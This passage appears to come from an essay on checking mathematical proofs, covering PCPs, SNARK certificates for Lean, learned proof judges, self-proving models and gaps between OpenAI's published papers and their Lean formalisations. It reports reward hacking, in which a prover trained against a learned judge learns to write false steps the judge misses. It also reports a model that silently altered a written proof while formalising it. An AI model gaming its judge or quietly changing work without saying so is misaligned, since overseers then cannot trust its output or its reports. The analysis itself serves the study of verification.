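Half the selections expose the error. The same is true for a ring of any odd size, because a single bad pair changes the result exactly when its coin comes up heads. If there are several bad pairs, an odd number of them is selected half the time. So one lookup exposes a false claim with probability 1/2, and the chance that 20 independent lookups all miss it is less than one in a million.

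A cheat might fill the table with values that don't come from any colouring. To guard against this, the reader picks two random sets of points and checks that their entries add up (with 1 + 1 = 0) to the entry for the set of points that are in exactly one of them. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proved that a table that nearly always passes this test agrees almost everywhere with the table of some real colouring. The reader can avoid relying on the few remaining bad entries by computing each needed value from two other entries, chosen at random.

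This table would have 2²⁹⁵¹¹ entries, so it is useful only as an illustration. Practical encodings use polynomials instead. Just as two different straight lines meet in at most one point, two different polynomials of degree d agree in at most d points. If an author stores a proof as the values of a polynomial at far more than d points, changing the proof anywhere changes nearly all the stored values.

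### The PCP theorem

Such encodings are the basis of probabilistically checkable proofs, or PCPs. Two papers completed the central theorem in 1992, one by Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra and the other by Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy. For any formal system whose proofs a program can check efficiently, there is an encoding and a randomised checker with these properties:

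- If a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, the encoded proof always passes.
- If it has no such proof, any file that anyone submits fails with probability at least 1/2.
- The checker reads a fixed number of bits of the file, however large n is, and flips a number of coins proportional to log n.

Complexity theorists write the theorem as NP = PCP(O(log n), O(1)). Johan Håstad later showed that three bits are enough if the chance of error is allowed to be slightly higher than 1/2. Repeating the test reduces this chance, as in the ring example.

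The encoded file is longer than the original proof. In the first constructions its length was a power of n, and by 2007 Eli Ben-Sasson, Sudan and Irit Dinur had reduced it to n times a power of log n. The author must write the complete proof and then encode it, which takes more work than checking the proof once. Only the readers save time, and they still have to read the statement in full.

The author must also finalize the file before the reader chooses which bits to read. An author who knew the choice in advance could make up consistent values for just those bits.

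### A certificate that fits in a margin

Joe Kilian showed in 1992 how to avoid sending the long file. The proof's author computes a short fingerprint of the whole encoded proof with a cryptographic hash function and sends only that. When the reader asks for particular bits, the author returns them with a few more hash values, which show that the bits belong to the fingerprinted file. Silvio Micali then removed the need for this exchange by using the hash function to select the bits, so the author can produce a single short certificate that anyone can check.

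Later systems use many other constructions, and their certificates are called SNARKs. In *zkPi* (2024), Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh built the first SNARK for Lean. A zkPi certificate shows that its author has a Lean proof of a public theorem but reveals almost nothing else about the proof. A company could use one to show that secret software meets a specification. The certificates are short enough to fit in the margin of a book.

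Making these certificates is slow. With a limit of 4.5 minutes per theorem, zkPi succeeded on 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in mathlib. An ordinary kernel checks most such theorems in a fraction of a second. Ix, an experimental open-source platform, has the same aim for Lean 4, and developers could also run an existing checker inside a general system that certifies the execution of any program. But even if certifying a check took only a thousand times as long as running it, Tomar's theorem, where a certificate would be most useful, would need 530 million processor-hours.

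A certificate also adds assumptions. A PCP's guarantee holds no matter who wrote the proof, but someone with enough computing power or a way to break the cryptography could forge a certificate. Some schemes require a setup in which people generate secret random numbers and destroy them, and anyone who kept a copy could forge certificates. The scheme itself may also be flawed. In 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind the digital currency Zcash, discovered a flaw in a published scheme that experts had studied for years. The flaw would have let an attacker create counterfeit coins.

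Even a perfect certificate shows only that a particular checker accepted a proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar could have certified that Lean's official kernel accepted his "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. That certificate would have been genuine, and it would still pass today, although the developers have since repaired the kernel. Other people can replay a proof on the repaired version only if its owner publishes it. A certificate should therefore name the exact version of the checker, and the proof's owner should keep the proof so that somebody can certify it again.

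### Judges that learn

Neither method works on ordinary mathematical prose, because no program defines which informal steps are valid. After trying ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge, OpenAI noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Experts are scarce, so developers train models to review proofs.

Process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution, are useful for choosing between attempts at a problem. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. When it picked the most promising of 1,860 attempts at each of 500 competition problems, 78.2% of its choices had the right final answer, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on final answers.

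Comparisons with expert graders are less encouraging. *Proof or Bluff?*, by Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues, compared grades from people and two language models on AI solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The models inflated the scores by up to a factor of 20. Later that year, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, by Thang Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reported that scores from an automatic grader with access to reference solutions had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with experts' scores. In a separate test, models without reference solutions gave each of 1,000 proofs one of four grades, and the best model agreed with the experts on little more than half.

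In Feng and colleagues' work on open Erdős problems, mathematicians graded 200 solutions that a learned judge had selected and found 137 of them (68.5%) fundamentally flawed.

These graders predate the best models of late 2026, and newer ones are probably better. But a higher score per step wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

### Why 99% per step isn't enough

If one step in a 100-step proof is false, a judge that approves every step judges 99 of them correctly but still accepts an invalid proof. Per-step accuracy mostly measures how a judge treats correct steps, because they far outnumber false ones.

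A stricter judge has the opposite problem of rejecting correct proofs. If it has an independent 1% chance of wrongly objecting to each correct step, it will object to at least one step in 63% of flawless 100-step proofs. It is practically certain to object to a flawless proof with 29,511 steps.

As with unfaithful statements, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong also depends on what the prover submits. Suppose a judge catches 95% of false steps, and a prover submits 20 correct proofs and 1,000 that each contain one false step. The judge will accept about 50 of the flawed proofs and at most 20 correct ones, so most of the proofs it accepts will be wrong.

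Training the prover against the judge makes this worse. The 95% describes the false steps in some test set. A prover rewarded whenever the judge approves will learn to write more of the false steps the judge misses. In the extreme case, all its wrong proofs pass while the judge still scores 95% on the old test. DeepSeek cited this kind of reward hacking as one reason it didn't use process reward models to train its R1 model in 2025.

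Developers can try to keep the judge ahead of the prover. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a judge of written proofs and a second model that checks whether the flaws the judge reports are real. As the prover improved, DeepSeek used more computation to judge new proofs that were hard to assess, then retrained the judge on the results. This may keep the error rate low, but nobody can derive a bound on it, because the next version of the prover may make new kinds of mistakes.

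### Self-proving models

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a stricter arrangement in which a self-proving model must convince a fixed verification program that its answer is right. People prove in advance that the program will reject any wrong answer, except with a small known probability, whatever the input and whichever model wrote it.

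Their experiment trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, the model should answer 6 and supply two further numbers, such as −1 and 3:

```
84 = 14 · 6  and  30 = 5 · 6      so 6 divides both
84 · (−1) + 30 · 3 = 6            so every common divisor divides 6
```

An answer of 3 from the model would fail. The number 3 divides both 84 and 30, but 84u + 30v is a multiple of 6 for all whole numbers u and v, so it never equals 3.

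Learning to prove an answer to the verifier was harder than learning to give the right answer. After training on examples of accepted answers, the model gave the right divisor almost every time but proved it correct in only about 60% of cases. Adding the intermediate steps of the calculation to the examples raised the proof rate to about 96%.

The two figures measure how useful the model is. The guarantee comes entirely from the verifier and would hold even for an untrained model. In this sense, a learned prover that submits its work to a sound Lean kernel is already close to a self-proving model. The method can't yet help with informal proofs, because the verifier would have to be another learned judge, and nobody can prove such a guarantee for one.

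### A checked proof next to an unchecked paper

AI companies now often publish a paper in ordinary language together with a Lean proof. Readers may assume that the Lean proof confirms the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show with small examples why it may not. One concerns the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every real x ≥ −1.

They gave GPT-6 Astra this claim with a written proof that factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the product is −1. When asked to turn the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

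Their main case is the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, that OpenAI announced in September 2026. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. The difference isn't a typo, because the two versions add up different infinite series, and Bastounis and colleagues found the same difference in other parts of the code. A bound on the pressure also differs between the paper and the code, in both its formula and its proof.

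They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution of the problem, and that OpenAI has replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, because it uses only its own lemmas, not the paper's. But a mathematician who uses the paper's m + 4 lemma elsewhere is relying on a result that hasn't been machine-checked.

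Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no program can always translate it faithfully. People can still compare an individual paper with its Lean file, which is how the mismatches were found.

The same mismatch would be more serious in a partly formal argument, where a kernel has checked some lemmas and informal text joins them. If Lean had proved only the m + 5 lemma, and the text then applied the m + 4 version, the conclusion would rest on something nobody had checked. If an argument has three informal joins, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 6%, however many lemmas the kernel has checked. The formal parts do save effort, since a referee can concentrate on the joins.

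### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the groups and special cases for another 27%.

OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, said the company was sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs". According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI had formalised the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. OpenAI had promised to add more, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave a figure of about 42% on 29 November.

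*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the results in computer science and related fields, puts a badge on each group of manuscripts that has a formalisation. A group contains about two manuscripts on average, so the badge alone doesn't show which results Lean's kernel has checked. The guide also quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

On 7 October, a day after releasing them, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify hypotheses, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) describes.

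Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery of the mistakes to an internal audit at OpenAI, whereas Infobae's November report credits outside experts. The reports don't state whether any of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. A theorem with a faithful Lean proof would still hold despite a sign error in the text.

Checking the rest will be slow. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven notable. Only one had a Lean proof, Infobae reports. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about results without a Lean proof. Some of the texts are also hard to review. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one mathematician described how a colleague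 couldn't follow a paper on one of his favourite problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, asked about one of the prominent results, called it "a serious hallucination". Given how learned judges compare with experts, that verdict justifies examining the proof but not rejecting it.

The 300 formalised results are weak evidence about the other 419, because they aren't a random sample. Nobody can formalise a wrong proof without repairing it, so errors are concentrated in the manuscripts that have no Lean version. If 5% of the 719 main results, or 36, were false and all the formal statements were faithful, all 36 would be among the other 419, so about 9% of those would be false.

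At first, it was unclear whether the formal statements matched the original problems, and on 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that they did. Later that month, Buzzard told a meeting at the Royal Society that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

Reviewers did more of this comparison for a later OpenAI result, a 1,147-page manuscript on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles. A committee of five physicists held it back for about a month. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and a critic of the release, writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments of the central part mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. He calls the assessments of two other parts highly incomplete. He also disputes OpenAI's account of what the results mean for physics,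 and comparing the manuscript with its Lean code can't settle that question.
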